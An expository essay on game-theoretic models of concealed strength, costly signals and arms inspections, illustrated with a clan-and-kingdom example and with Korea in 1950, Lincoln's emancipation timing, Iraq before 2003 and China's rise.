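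In 1950, American leaders saw few signs that China would intervene in force in Korea. Slantchev (2010), in *Feigning Weakness*, notes that they had not seen China send large numbers of troops south of the Yalu River, prepare Beijing for air raids or mobilise its economy. China had also let the best moment to intervene pass, just after the American landing at Inchon. In late November, American commanders estimated that at most about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" faced more than 440,000 United Nations troops. General MacArthur then launched an offensive that was supposed to bring his men home by Christmas.

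More than 300,000 Chinese soldiers were already in North Korea, and they defeated the offensive. They had marched over mountain roads and hidden themselves, their animals and their equipment by day. Units that had to move in daylight had orders to stop moving if an aircraft appeared, and officers could shoot anyone who didn't.

Secrecy made China's attack more effective, but China lost a chance to prevent war with the UN forces. Schelling thought the UN forces might have been content to stop around Pyongyang if China had entered openly and early.

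### Why a strong side might ask for little

Slantchev explains the secrecy with an ultimatum in which only the side making the demand knows how strong it is. Suppose a clan demands a share of a valley worth 1, and the kingdom can accept or refuse. If the kingdom refuses, it decides whether to call up its reserves, and then the two go to war.

A strong clan would beat an unprepared kingdom 70% of the time and a prepared one 40% of the time. For a weak clan, the figures are 10% and 5%. War lowers each side's payoff by 0.05, and the reserves lower the kingdom's by another 0.1. At the start, the kingdom thinks the clan is equally likely to be strong or weak.

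Calling up the reserves lowers a strong clan's chance of winning by 0.3 but a weak clan's by only 0.05, so the kingdom finds it worth giving up 0.1 to do so only against a strong clan. It calls them up if it thinks the clan has more than a 0.2 chance of being strong. A strong clan therefore wants the kingdom to know its strength while they bargain, but not if they end up fighting. The table shows an equilibrium in which strong clans sometimes hide their strength.

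| | Clan demands 0.55 | Clan demands 0.27 |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the demand | Three-quarters of strong clans | All weak clans and a quarter of strong ones |
| Chance that the clan is strong | 1 | 0.2 |
| Chance that the kingdom refuses | 92.5% | 25% |
| Does the kingdom call up its reserves? | Yes | No |
| Value of war to a strong clan | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Average result for a strong clan | 0.365 | 0.365 |
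| Average result for a weak clan | 0.04 | 0.215 |

A strong clan that asks for 0.27 gives up a better deal, but if war comes, it fights an unprepared kingdom. Weak clans benefit too. The kingdom would concede only 0.15 to a clan it knew to be weak, but it usually concedes 0.27 because the clan might be hiding its strength.

A kingdom that took the small demand as proof of weakness would do badly. It would expect 0.85 from a war with any clan that asked for 0.27, so it would refuse and leave its reserves at home. Every strong clan would then ask for 0.27, since a surprise war is worth 0.65 to it, and weak clans would ask for a safe 0.15 instead. The kingdom would fight only strong clans, without its reserves, and would get 0.25 from each war instead of the 0.73 it would have kept by accepting the demand.

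### When hiding is worthwhile

In general, let w and s be the amounts by which the kingdom's preparations lower a weak and a strong clan's chance of winning, and let k be the cost of preparing. Slantchev assumes that k lies between w and s. The kingdom then prepares if the chance that the clan is strong is above

q = (k − w) / (s − w)

Strong clans hide only if the kingdom's starting estimate of their strength, p, is above q, since otherwise it wouldn't prepare for any clan. The value of q also can't be too low, or weak clans would prefer a smaller demand that the kingdom is certain to accept. When these conditions hold, the share of strong clans that hide is

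q(1 − p) / (p(1 − q))

Strong clans hide more often when preparing is expensive for the kingdom. They hide less often when the kingdom already suspects that they are strong. If p were 0.8 instead of 0.5, only about 6% would hide. (The article's text puts this the other way round, but its formula gives this result.)

A bigger advantage from surprise makes hiding rarer. If a strong clan could beat an unprepared kingdom 90% of the time, only one in eight strong clans would hide, because the kingdom would call up its reserves at a much lower level of suspicion. Strong clans hide more often if they have a better chance against a prepared kingdom. If that chance rose from 40% to 50%, half of them would hide.

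For some parameter values, the model also has equilibria in which strong sides always reveal their strength. Slantchev prefers the equilibria in which they hide it, partly because the side making the demand can do better in them.

### Fighting harder against an opponent that looks strong

In a real war, both sides also choose how hard to fight. In the manuscript of the article, Slantchev (2009) adds a version in which each side's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. He proves that war becomes worse for a strong side as its opponent grows surer that the side is strong, because the opponent fights harder. He names this result after Sun Tzu, the ancient Chinese strategist, who advised generals to pretend to be weak to make the enemy arrogant.

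In a numerical example from Slantchev's (2008) slides on *Feigning Weakness*, each side is unsure of the other's strength. A strong side demands 0.91 of the prize 70% of the time and pretends to be weak by demanding 0.45 the rest of the time. The other side refuses the large demand 70% of the time and the small one 27% of the time. If war follows, it is worth 0.20 to a strong side that has revealed its strength and 0.31 to one that has hidden it.

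According to the manuscript's formulas, the extra 0.11 arises because the opponent puts in about a third less effort when it thinks it is probably facing a weak side. This raises the hidden side's chance of winning from 44% to 55%. The opponent thinks its own chance is 71%, but against a strong side it is 45%.

Deception also makes it harder for the deceiver to judge the opponent's strength. If the opponent starts taking bold risks, the deceiver can't treat this as evidence of strength, because the deception may have made the opponent overconfident. Both sides may then go to war expecting to win.

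One result weakens the case for hiding strength. In the 2009 version, where only one side has a secret, Slantchev could find feints only when the other side always accepts the small demand, so the hidden strength never surprises anyone. He suspects this is a quirk of the formula he chose for the odds of winning a war. The simpler model behind the clan example does allow a war after a feint.

### Does this explain Korea?

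China had a choice like the clan's. It could have shown its army and demanded that all UN forces stay south of the 38th parallel, but if the Americans were determined to unite Korea, they would have prepared for a much harder fight. American air power might also have destroyed the Chinese troops before they reached the front. At one point China instead made a modest demand with nothing visible to back it up, asking only that American troops stay south and saying that South Korean troops could cross.

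Many scholars think that China's threats were credible and that Washington was wrong to dismiss them, while others think China was eager to fight. Slantchev rejects both views, but he admits that his sketch leaves out much of the domestic politics. He also accepts that by the time Mao decided to intervene, China may have been unable to deter the United States without open Soviet support. If so, China gave up little by hiding its army, and the military value of surprise explains the secrecy about as well as his model does.

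Whichever explanation is right, the Americans treated the lack of visible preparations as evidence that China would not fight with a large force, and they were wrong. Slantchev concludes that an observer can't safely infer weakness when an opponent doesn't take a costly action that would have proved its strength.

He thinks the same reasoning might explain why states sign secret defensive alliances. A public alliance would deter an enemy better, but it would also give the enemy a reason to arm or find allies of its own. Trager's model of diplomacy also has the most resolved states sometimes keeping quiet so that the other side won't prepare. Leaders who can't hide their resolve, which may include those in many democracies, could therefore be at a disadvantage in a crisis.

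### Giving up an advantage to prove strength

A strong side can also hold back because it wants the other side to notice. In the summer of 1862, after a series of defeats near Richmond, President Lincoln proposed to free all slaves in Confederate-held territory. Emancipation would have hurt the Confederacy, but Secretary of State Seward advised him to wait. Britain and France were considering intervening on the Confederate side, and Seward thought the proclamation would look desperate. Lincoln waited until the Union had won the battle of Antietam.

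The political scientist Noam Reich (2022), in *Signaling Strength with Handicaps*, uses this case to introduce a model in which a state shows its strength by making itself weaker. The state makes a final offer and can at the same time choose to fight below full capacity if the offer fails. Stronger states accept larger handicaps, and opponents are more likely to back down when they see one.

Accepting a handicap can show strength only if the handicap hurts strong states less than weak ones. Suppose a strong clan demands 0.78 of a valley from a kingdom, and each side would lose 0.1 in a war. A weak clan can get 0.4 by asking for less. The kingdom has to refuse the larger demand often enough to deter weak clans from making it too.

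| | No handicap | Clan sends some of its warriors home |
|---|---|---|
| Strong clan's chance of winning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Weak clan's chance of winning | 0.30 | 0 |
| How often the kingdom must refuse to stop weak clans from copying | 66% | 43% |
| Average result for a strong clan | 0.66 | 0.69 |

A weak clan would be sure to lose a war without its warriors, so a smaller risk of war is enough to deter it from sending them home. The strong clan does better because it fights less often. But if sending warriors home also cut the strong clan's chance of winning by 0.3, it would average at most 0.57, so it would keep its warriors.

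The kingdom must still fight sometimes, or weak clans would copy the handicap too. Reich finds that handicaps are especially useful to the strongest states. If an opponent would never want to fight such a state, weaker states can safely make the same demand, and only the handicap distinguishes it from them.

The idea comes from biology, where Grafen modelled it formally in *Biological Signals as Handicaps* (1990). *Is Signalling of Fighting Ability Costlier for Weaker Individuals?* (1997) concludes that if animals reveal their fighting ability through the burden their signals place on them, a signal must burden stronger animals less, which is close to what Reich assumes.

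*Signaling Strength through Power Sharing* applies similar reasoning to governments that face sanctions. In its model, strong governments always share power with their domestic opposition, which weakens them, but weak governments sometimes do the same, so sharing power is only partial proof of strength. *A signaling theory of self-handicapping* found in two experiments with 400 participants that people handicapped themselves more often when doing so was unlikely to change the outcome. This fits the idea that a handicap appeals most to those who lose little by it.

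Lincoln's case is less clear. It shows that he and Seward thought about how an act of war would look abroad. But by the time Lincoln issued the proclamation, foreign governments also had news of a Union victory, so it is hard to tell what they learned from the delay. British newspapers still mocked the proclamation as his "last card".

Reich notes that Slantchev assumes the opposite. In Slantchev's model, the kingdom's preparations hurt a strong clan more than a weak one, whereas Reich's handicap hurts a strong clan less. This suggests that a side whose strength depends on surprise has reason to hide it, while a side with strength to spare can give some up in public.

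### When the resolved side does nothing

In both of these models, a costly action is a sign of strength or resolve. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) shows how it can become a sign of weakness. A defender holds something that a challenger may try to take. A resolved defender would fight for it, and an unresolved one would give it up. Before the challenger decides, the defender can sink costs, for example by holding expensive military exercises.

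Normally the defender already knows how resolved it is when it chooses what to spend. In one of the article's examples, the prize is worth 0.8 to an unresolved defender, and 40% of challengers would back off if they were sure the defender would fight. An unresolved defender that passed for a resolved one would therefore gain 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 on average. A resolved defender has to spend at least that much to prevent imitation.

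Now suppose the defender publicly adopts a binding rule before it knows how much it will care about the prize. The rule fixes what the defender will spend if it turns out to be resolved and if it doesn't, but leaves it free to fight or give way. Because an unresolved defender can't break the rule, the signal no longer has to be too expensive to copy. The two types only have to act differently, so one can do nothing while the other takes the cheapest visible action, which costs 0.1 in the illustration.

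The defender saves money on average if the less likely type is the one that pays to signal. The table shows the average cost of signalling for two starting probabilities that the defender is resolved.

| Arrangement | Resolved with probability 0.2 | Resolved with probability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| No rule: resolved defender spends 0.32 | 0.064 | 0.256 |
| Rule: resolved defender spends 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
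| Rule: unresolved defender spends 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

Sawada and colleagues prove that the best rule switches when the chance that the defender will fight passes one half. Then the defender shows that it will fight by doing nothing, and that it won't by holding exercises. The proof needs some technical conditions, which hold under common assumptions about challengers if the prize is valuable enough compared with the cost of war. The rule doesn't make war more likely, because the challenger learns the same thing as it would without the rule.

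The reversal would disappear if the defender could choose freely after learning its type. An unresolved defender would lose 0.1 by announcing that it won't fight. By staying quiet, it would avoid that loss and also pass for a resolved defender, which is worth 0.32. Every unresolved defender would therefore stay quiet, and the challenger would learn nothing from silence.

Sawada and colleagues suggest that laws or automated systems could make such a rule binding. They point to existing plans that match levels of threat with visible and expensive measures, such as the American DEFCON alert system. During the Cuban missile crisis, the alert was using up large amounts of spare parts, but Defense Secretary Robert McNamara warned that the Soviet Union would notice at once if the United States lowered it. These plans show that governments can decide their signals in advance, but the article gives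 no example of a state using the reversed rule.

The paper leaves open what happens if a defender can sometimes override its rule. Suppose the chance that a defender is resolved is 0.8, and an unresolved defender avoids paying half the time. Silence then raises the chance that the defender is resolved only to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5), or about 0.89.

A resolved state may also have no interest in signalling, even without a rule. Reich argues this in *Dynamic Screening*, which models a crisis as a contest in which each side can attack, concede or keep waiting at some loss to itself. A state that expects to do well in a war has little reason to bear that loss for a peaceful settlement, so it attacks early. The least resolved states concede early because they fear an attack. The states that negotiate longest are moderately resolved, and their rivals read extensive diplomacy as hesitation.

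In that model, a state that makes no effort to prove its resolve might be about to attack. But if a long time passes without an attack, its opponent can conclude that it isn't among the most resolved states.

### Telling hidden strength from real weakness

A feint, a handicap and a reversed rule can all make a strong or determined side look passive, but an observer would need different information to recognise each one.

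| Why a strong or resolved side holds back | What else the observer should see | What the observer needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| To surprise an unprepared opponent | A small demand, or none | Whether it has hidden forces, and how much it would lose if its opponent prepared |
| To show that it can afford a handicap | A large demand | Whether it really had the advantage it gave up, and how badly a weak side would miss it |
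| Because a rule tells the resolved type to do nothing | A public rule that predates the dispute | Whether the rule is binding, and whether resolve was likely to begin with |

A side using a handicap or a rule wants the observer to understand it, so it has good reason to make the relevant facts public. If the observer can find no such rule, it shouldn't interpret silence as the kind of resolve that Sawada and colleagues describe. If a quiet side makes no demand and had no obvious advantage to give up, the observer has little reason to think it is displaying a handicap.

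A feint is much harder to rule out, because the hidden side behaves exactly as a weak one would. In the clan example, the small demand lowers the chance that the clan is strong from 0.5 to 0.2. Watching the clan for longer wouldn't help if weak clans behaved the same way. The kingdom needs evidence that the clan doesn't control, such as the result of an inspection. In Korea, the Americans relied partly on reconnaissance flights, which the Chinese had taken great care to evade.

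The kingdom can also make it pointless for a clan to hide its strength by finding a cheaper way to prepare. If calling up its reserves cost less than 0.05, the kingdom would do so before fighting any clan, and a strong clan couldn't surprise it by looking weak. But if the kingdom called up its reserves before the clan had demanded anything, a peaceful clan might think an attack was coming.

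## Should the stronger agent insist on inspecting the weaker one?

An inspection would show the kingdom whether a quiet clan has hidden weapons. If the clan has none, the kingdom no longer needs to fear it, but also learns that it could attack safely. A clan with no hidden weapons may therefore refuse inspectors, and a kingdom that insists on them may give the clan a reason to arm.

*How (and When) to Communicate with Enemies* (Sobel, 1992) describes two countries in an arms race, each of which would attack if it knew it had more weapons. A failed attack would be very bad for the attacker, so doubt about the other side's strength can stop both from attacking. If countries can prove how many weapons they have, well-armed ones will do so to deter attacks. A country that offers no proof then looks weak, which makes an attack on it more likely. Eventually no doubt remains, and one country attacks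 the other in almost all circumstances.

Suppose half of all clans are armed, and any kingdom gains 1 by attacking an unarmed clan. Four in five kingdoms would lose 2 by attacking an armed clan, and the other, bolder kingdoms would lose only 0.5. If clans can't prove that they are armed, most kingdoms expect to lose 0.5 by attacking, so they don't attack. The bold ones expect to gain 0.25, so they do. If clans can prove it, an armed clan can deter the bold kingdoms by showing its weapons. But then every kingdom knows that a clan with nothing to show is unarmed, and attacks it. Before a clan knows whether it will be armed, its risk of attack is 20% if clans can't prove their strength and 50% if they can.

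In Sobel's model, doubt helps weak countries and hurts strong ones because it keeps the strong from taking advantage of the weak. But Sobel takes each country's strength as given. Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, let the weaker country decide whether to arm, and find that doubt can then benefit the stronger country too.

### Inspectors who see weapons but not intentions

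In Baliga and Sjöström's model, the weaker country starts without advanced weapons and can pay for a programme that may fail. Only the weaker country knows the result. It then decides whether to admit inspectors, who never make mistakes and cost almost nothing. Finally, the stronger country decides whether to attack.

The inspectors can't see what the weaker country would do with its weapons. The country is probably "normal", but it may be "crazy", which here means that it might share its weapons with terrorists or use them in some other way that hurts the stronger country. A crazy country is still rational but has different goals from a normal one.

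The weaker country also doesn't know whether the stronger one would gain or lose by attacking an unarmed opponent. Suppose the stronger country's payoff from attacking is 4 lower if the opponent is armed. Leaving an armed opponent alone does it 5 units of harm if the opponent is crazy and 1 if it is normal. If the chance of crazy is 0.1, the expected harm is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4. The stronger country will attack an opponent it knows to be armed only if its gain from attacking an unarmed one, minus 4, is better than −1.4, so that gain must be above 2.6.

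| Type of stronger country | Gain from attacking an unarmed opponent | If the opponent is unarmed | If it is armed and probably normal | If it is armed and surely crazy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dove | Below 0 | Doesn't attack | Doesn't attack | Attacks if the gain is above −1 |
| Opportunist | Between 0 and 2.6 | Attacks | Doesn't attack | Attacks |
| Hawk | Above 2.6 | Attacks | Attacks | Attacks |

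Inspections are useful mainly to opportunists, because a dove or a hawk will usually act the same way whatever the inspectors find. Weapons deter an opportunist unless having them makes the weaker country look crazy.

### Two ways to play the same game

To see how the weaker country responds, suppose the stronger country's gain is equally likely to be anything from −2 to 3. Then 40% of stronger countries are doves, 52% are opportunists and 8% are hawks. A weapons programme costs 1.04 and works half the time. The weaker country loses 5 if it is attacked while unarmed and 1 if it is attacked while armed.

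In the equilibrium that Baliga and Sjöström call full disclosure, the stronger country always finds out whether the weaker one is armed. Opportunists and hawks attack an unarmed country, so its risk of attack is 60%. Only hawks attack an armed one, which reduces the risk to 8%. A normal weaker country therefore expects to lose 3 if it doesn't try to arm and 2.58 if it does, including the cost of the programme. Every weaker country tries to arm, and half of them succeed.

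The same numbers also allow a full ambiguity equilibrium, in which nobody admits inspectors. Normal weaker countries try to arm only a third of the time and crazy ones always try, so the overall chance that a weaker country is armed is 20%. The stronger country attacks if its gain is above 0.4, which happens 52% of the time.

An unarmed country that admitted inspectors would raise its risk of attack from 52% to 60%. An armed country may also have reason to refuse them, even though revealing its weapons could deter opportunists. If the stronger country takes anyone who reveals weapons to be crazy, it will attack whenever its gain is above −1, and the risk rises to 80%. According to Baliga and Sjöström, a North Korean vice foreign minister gave visiting American scientists a similar reason for his government's ambiguity. He said that if they went home and reported that the North had nuclear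 weapons, the United States might act against it.

No country reveals weapons in this equilibrium, so the theorist has to assume that the stronger country would be suspicious of one that did, as with the kingdom's belief about a raid that never happens. Baliga and Sjöström argue that this suspicion is reasonable because a crazy country values its weapons more in peacetime, so it gains more by avoiding an attack and would be more eager to try showing them. But in the full-disclosure equilibrium, every country tries to arm, so revealing weapons isn't suspicious. The model doesn't predict which equilibrium real countries would settle on.

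### What the stronger country gains by not looking

The table shows the stronger country's average result in each equilibrium.

| Stronger country's gain from attacking an unarmed opponent | Full disclosure | Full ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (dove) | −0.70 | −0.40 |
| 0.4 (opportunist) | −0.50 | −0.40 |
| 1 (opportunist) | −0.20 | 0.20 |
| 3 (hawk) | 1.00 | 2.20 |

Even opportunists do better without inspections, although they sometimes attack an armed country by mistake. This is because a stronger country can't credibly promise to leave the weaker one alone if inspectors find no weapons. Without inspections, it can't single out unarmed countries, so weaker countries have less reason to arm.

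The weaker country hardly benefits from disclosure in this example. It expects to lose 2.60 under ambiguity and 2.58 under disclosure, plus the small cost of inspections. Ambiguity protects it from opportunists with little to gain when it is unarmed, but exposes it when it is armed to opportunists with more to gain, whom visible weapons would have deterred.

Ambiguity benefits every type of stronger country only if the programme costs between about 0.99 and 1.10. If it costs more, a normal weaker country won't try to arm even when it can't hide the result, so the stronger country gains nothing from ambiguity. Inspections then prevent an arms programme, but they still leave the weaker country with a 60% risk of attack. If the programme costs less than 0.99, ambiguity doesn't discourage arming enough, and some opportunists would rather know whom they are facing.

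### Who asks for inspections?

In Baliga and Sjöström's third equilibrium, the stronger country begins with cheap talk, sending either a tough message, which amounts to a demand for inspections, or a conciliatory one. If the programme now costs only 0.8, opportunists with gains between 0.28 and 1.48 demand inspections. All other types, including doves and hawks, send the conciliatory message.

After a demand, the weaker country always tries to arm, and it reveals any weapons it gets. After a conciliatory message, a normal weaker country tries to arm 69% of the time and never admits inspectors. Opportunists, who fall between the doves and the hawks, accept a greater risk that the weaker country will arm because they will use what they learn. Doves and hawks have already decided what to do, so they only want to discourage it from arming.

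As in the earlier arms-race model, the most and the least dangerous countries send the same soothing message. The stronger country still attacks 40% of the time after sending it. If hawks were much more common than doves, the weaker country would arm anyway, and the arrangement would collapse.

In this model, a demand for inspections is an even worse sign for an unarmed country. Every stronger country that makes the demand will attack if the weaker one has no weapons and hold back if it has some. An unarmed country can't avoid an attack by refusing, because the stronger one takes refusal as proof that there are no weapons.

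### When the stronger country only fears the weapons

The results change if the stronger country has no wish to attack an unarmed neighbour. *Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2017) models a stronger country that wants only to destroy a bomb if there is one. The weaker country secretly decides whether to build one. If it hasn't, it can open its facilities to prove this, and the stronger country then leaves it alone. If it keeps them closed, the stronger country has to rely on an imperfect intelligence service.

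Opening up to inspection can humiliate a government or make it look weak at home. Some countries would accept this to avoid an attack, but others would rather be attacked, so they never open up. The stronger country doesn't know which kind it faces.

In the article's example, 90% of weaker countries are high-cost, and the intelligence service is right 80% of the time. The payoffs are those of a weaker country that badly wants the bomb.

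| Outcome | Weaker country | Stronger country |
|---|---|---|
| Bomb, no attack | 1 | 0 |
| No bomb, no attack | 0.15 | 1 |
| No bomb, attack | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Bomb, attack | 0 | 0.7 |

Low-cost countries open their facilities, and high-cost countries build the bomb 82% of the time. The stronger country always attacks if its intelligence service reports a bomb. It also attacks 37.5% of the time when the service reports no bomb.

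The second kind of attack can hit a country that never built a bomb, even after the intelligence service correctly reports that it has none. The stronger country knows that a closed country must be high-cost, since a low-cost one would have opened. Most high-cost countries build the bomb, and the service misses one bomb in five, so the chance of a bomb after an all-clear is still 53%. At 53%, the stronger country does equally well by attacking or waiting. If it always waited after an all-clear, every high-cost country would build.

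Counting false alarms as well, an unarmed country that stays closed has a 50% chance of suffering an attack. One that opens has none.

Better intelligence can protect an unarmed country that won't open. If the service were right 90% of the time, the stronger country would never attack after an all-clear. Only 11% of weaker countries would build a bomb, and the risk of attack for an unarmed one would fall to just under 10%. Even low-cost countries would then stay closed, because the remaining risk would bother them less than inspections. (By the article's formula, attacks after an all-clear stop when the service is right about 86% of the time. The article prints 82%, which doesn't fit its own payoffs.)

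In this model the weaker country benefits when its enemy has better intelligence, and Jelnov and colleagues suggest that it might gain by leaking accurate information about itself. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, an unarmed country that did this would encourage opportunists to attack.

The attacks on countries correctly identified as unarmed happen only because the weaker country cares so much about the bomb. If the two outcomes without a bomb were together worth at least 1 to it, instead of 0.25, the stronger country would never attack after an all-clear, however imprecise its intelligence was.

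### When good intelligence deters arming

In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) study a stronger country that may strike before a weaker one's new weapons are ready. They show that if the stronger country can see every military investment, the threat of a strike deters the weaker one from arming, and peace prevails. If it can't, the weaker country may arm in secret, and the stronger one may attack without firm evidence.

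In an invented example, the weaker country would lose 0.1 by arming and later gain 0.4 at the stronger country's expense. A preventive attack would leave the stronger country 0.2 worse off than a peaceful deal with an unarmed weaker country, so it would rather attack than let the weaker country arm. The stronger country detects an arms programme with probability p and never gets a false alarm.

If the stronger country attacks only when it detects a programme, the weaker country gains 0.4 × (1 − p) on average by starting one. When p is at least 0.75, this gain is no more than the 0.1 that the programme costs. The weaker country therefore stays unarmed, and the stronger one has no reason to attack.

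If p is only 0.5, there is no such peaceful equilibrium. The formulas in Debs and Monteiro's appendix imply that the weaker country arms two-thirds of the time. The stronger country attacks whenever it detects a programme, and half the time when it finds nothing. War breaks out in two-thirds of cases, and in a quarter of those wars the weaker country hadn't armed.

Transparency protects the weaker country from war here, but not from a hard bargain. When the stronger country is confident that its neighbour is unarmed, it offers only what the neighbour could expect to get by fighting. The neighbour accepts, as the soft neighbour did in the ultimatum, and the stronger country keeps everything saved by avoiding war.

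### Iraq before 2003

Iraq had chemical or biological weapons in the early 1990s but not in the late 1990s. Its leader, Saddam Hussein, seems to have encouraged uncertainty about them in both periods, a policy that an Iraqi general called "deterrence by doubt". When Saddam told his inner circle that Iraq no longer had such weapons, someone suggested removing all doubt about it. According to a study that Baliga and Sjöström cite, he refused because he thought the news would embolden his enemies to attack.

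Saddam let United Nations inspectors into the country but didn't cooperate fully. Jelnov and colleagues write that he worried about looking weak at home and in the Arab world, and about attacks by Iran and Israel. He also didn't expect foreign ground troops to reach the heart of Iraq, and thought his regime would survive a war. The United States and its allies invaded in 2003 and found that Iraq did not have the weapons they had feared.

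Baliga and Sjöström use a model to explain why an unarmed leader might avoid proving that he is unarmed. If Iran or Israel was an opportunist, doubt about whether Saddam was armed could protect him. But their model has only one stronger country, and they leave games with several to later work. Saddam faced several, and the doubt that might have deterred Iran helped to alarm the United States.

Jelnov and colleagues use a model to explain why a country might refuse to open itself to inspection even when refusing makes an attack more likely. They contrast Iraq with Iran, which agreed to limits and inspections in 2015. Sanctions were badly hurting Iran's economy, so it seems to have had less to lose on balance by opening. But Iraq isn't a clear example of a country being attacked after intelligence correctly found no weapons, because American intelligence before the war was at best faulty. They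 can say only that the United States might have attacked even if its intelligence had found none.

In Debs and Monteiro's account, Iraq couldn't credibly promise not to develop nuclear weapons, and the United States couldn't establish that Iraq wasn't trying to. This explanation doesn't require Saddam to have been unusually proud or stubborn. Responding on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, the political scientist David Lake identifies the model's key innovation as the delay between investing in weapons and being able to use them. During that delay, the stronger side can still attack without facing those weapons, so it may not wait for proof.

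The three explanations are compatible. Saddam could have been hiding weakness from his neighbours while the United States feared what he might build next. Evidence about Saddam's motives supports the first claim better than the second, which depends on what American leaders would have done with better information.

### Fear or greed

Transparency protects an unarmed weaker agent if the stronger one might attack because it fears weapons, since proof that there are none removes that reason. But if the stronger agent wants something the weaker one has and only the risk of resistance holds it back, the same proof makes an attack more likely.

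This also helps to explain why inspections look better in another model. Benson and Wen (2012), in *Nuclear Proliferation, Inspections, and Ambiguity*, find that inspections usually make peace more likely and arming less likely, and that doubt is best for both sides only in limited conditions. Their model contains no opportunists, because the stronger country always does worse by attacking an unarmed opponent than by leaving it alone. The stronger country can also pay the weaker one to give up its weapons, and it will pay more readily when inspectors can check that the weaker one has done so.

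Benson and Wen note that about 190 countries have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires inspections, and only India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea remain outside. They take this as a sign that the benefits of ambiguity are rare. But many members may never have wanted nuclear weapons or had an opportunistic neighbour to deter, so their choice doesn't show that inspections are safe for a country that has one.

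A weaker agent often won't know which kind of stronger agent it faces. In the example of full ambiguity, 85% of opportunists attack an unarmed country that stays closed. In the example of Jelnov and colleagues, a fearful stronger country attacks such a country 50% of the time. If the unarmed country opens up, every opportunist attacks and no fearful country does. If these rates stayed fixed, an unarmed country would be safer opening up when the chance of facing an opportunist is below about 77%. The rates would shift if both kinds of stronger country were possible, but even a fairly distrustful country might do better by opening up.

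The stronger agent can improve these odds by limiting what it could do after an inspection. In the example where a weapons programme costs 1.04, if opportunists could bind themselves not to attack a country that inspectors find unarmed, only hawks would attack it, and its risk of attack would fall from 60% to 8%. Trying to arm would then reduce a normal country's expected loss from attack by at most 0.16, much less than the programme costs, so the country would stay unarmed.

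A stronger agent whose only concern is the weaker agent's weapons needs to make the same commitment, because an opportunist would also say it had no wish to attack. If the stronger agent demands inspections without making that commitment, a weaker agent that would have stayed unarmed may start a weapons programme before the inspectors arrive.

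## What does restraint prove if the weaker agent is growing stronger?

Inspectors can tell the kingdom what weapons a clan has today. If the clan is growing, the kingdom also needs to know what the clan will do once it is stronger, and its behavior while weak may be a poor guide to that.

Suppose a hostile clan could seize a few of the kingdom's fields this year, worth 1 to the clan. The kingdom would then know the clan was hostile, cut off its trade, and post enough troops to stop it from growing or taking anything else. If the clan keeps quiet, the kingdom leaves it alone, and the clan eventually grows strong enough to seize the kingdom's port, worth 4. The clan counts later gains at nine-tenths of their value (economists call 0.9 its discount factor), so the port is worth 3.6 to it today, and a hostile clan waits. A benign clan wants neither the fields nor the port, so it keeps quiet too.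 In the updating formula from earlier, r is therefore 1, and the kingdom learns nothing about the clan's goals from a quiet year.

A hostile agent waits whenever

discount factor × later prize > present prize

The clan would wait even if it were much less patient and counted later gains at only 30% of their value, because 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, which is more than the 1 it would get by seizing the fields now. If the clan weren't growing and could take only the fields later, waiting would be worth 0.9, less than 1, so it would seize them now.

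### Rising powers and China after the Cold War

Yoder's 2026 article on reassurance and coercive bargaining treats growing power as a major obstacle to reassurance. A rising state has to behave well while others can punish it, but punishment becomes less effective as the state grows stronger.

The stronger state wants to learn the rising state's goals early, while it can still act on them. But Yoder's argument implies that early behaviour is the least informative, because the rising state is most constrained then. The rising state has less trouble judging the stronger one, which probably already revealed its goals when its power was at its peak.

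This was the American difficulty with China in the early 2000s. Later, as China's growth slowed and Americans increasingly saw the two countries' goals as incompatible, China moved from a policy of "hide capabilities and bide time" to one of "striving for achievement". It had played down its claims to Taiwan and the South China Sea, but now it openly stressed its willingness to fight for them. Yoder sees this as a move from reassurance to bargaining, since China had more to gain by looking determined once it could no longer hope to convince the United States that their goals were compatible.

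The change doesn't prove that China's earlier restraint was a pretence. A state that planned all along to overturn the international order might have acted this way, but so might one that wanted only to settle disputes near home. Yoder thinks China's goals are still quite ambiguous, even though most of the American foreign policy establishment now considers them incompatible with its own.

Growing power makes a state's threats more credible, unlike its restraint. If a rising state is willing to fight over an island today, it will probably be more willing when it is stronger. A rising state that cares little about the island has good reason to give way now instead of bluffing, because a war would come before it had grown stronger. An observer can therefore learn more from a growing state's firmness than from its good behaviour. The main exception is a state that needs the island to keep growing,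 which may fight for it sooner.

### Withdrawing to see what the weaker agent does

The stronger agent can try to change the weaker agent's options so that hostile and benign types choose differently, which game theorists call screening. One way is to increase what a hostile agent could gain by acting now. *Retrenchment as a Screening Mechanism* (Yoder, 2019) proposes doing this through retrenchment, which means withdrawing from a commitment such as the defence of a distant region. A hostile rising state then faces fewer constraints there and is more likely to try to change the region's order, so continued cooperation is better evidence of goodwill.

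In the clan example, suppose the kingdom thinks there is a 20% chance that the clan is hostile. The kingdom's trade depends on the port, so it would lose 40 in today's terms if the clan took the port. It would lose 10 by containing the clan. If it trusts a quiet clan, its average loss is therefore 0.2 × 40 = 8. That is less than 10, so the kingdom leaves the clan alone, and a hostile clan benefits from waiting.

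Now the kingdom withdraws its garrison from the uplands around the fields, and a hostile clan can take land worth 4 this year. If the clan doesn't take it, other herders soon will. The port is still worth only 3.6 to the clan today, so a hostile clan seizes the uplands. The kingdom then contains the clan and saves the port. If the clan leaves the uplands alone, the kingdom knows the clan is benign.

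To learn this, the kingdom gives up the uplands, a loss of 4 whoever settles there. In one case out of five, it also loses 10 containing the clan. Its average loss is therefore 4 + 2 = 6, compared with 8 for trusting every quiet clan. If the uplands were worth more than 6 to the kingdom, the withdrawal would be a mistake. The best places to leave are those that a hostile neighbour wants badly and the stronger agent can do without, though the people who live there may disagree.

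The opening also has to be temporary. If the uplands would still be free when the clan was strong enough to take the port, the clan could wait and seize both. Waiting would then be worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, and the kingdom would have given up the uplands without learning anything. The withdrawal also wouldn't expose a clan that valued the port at 5, since taking the port later would be worth 4.5 to it today.

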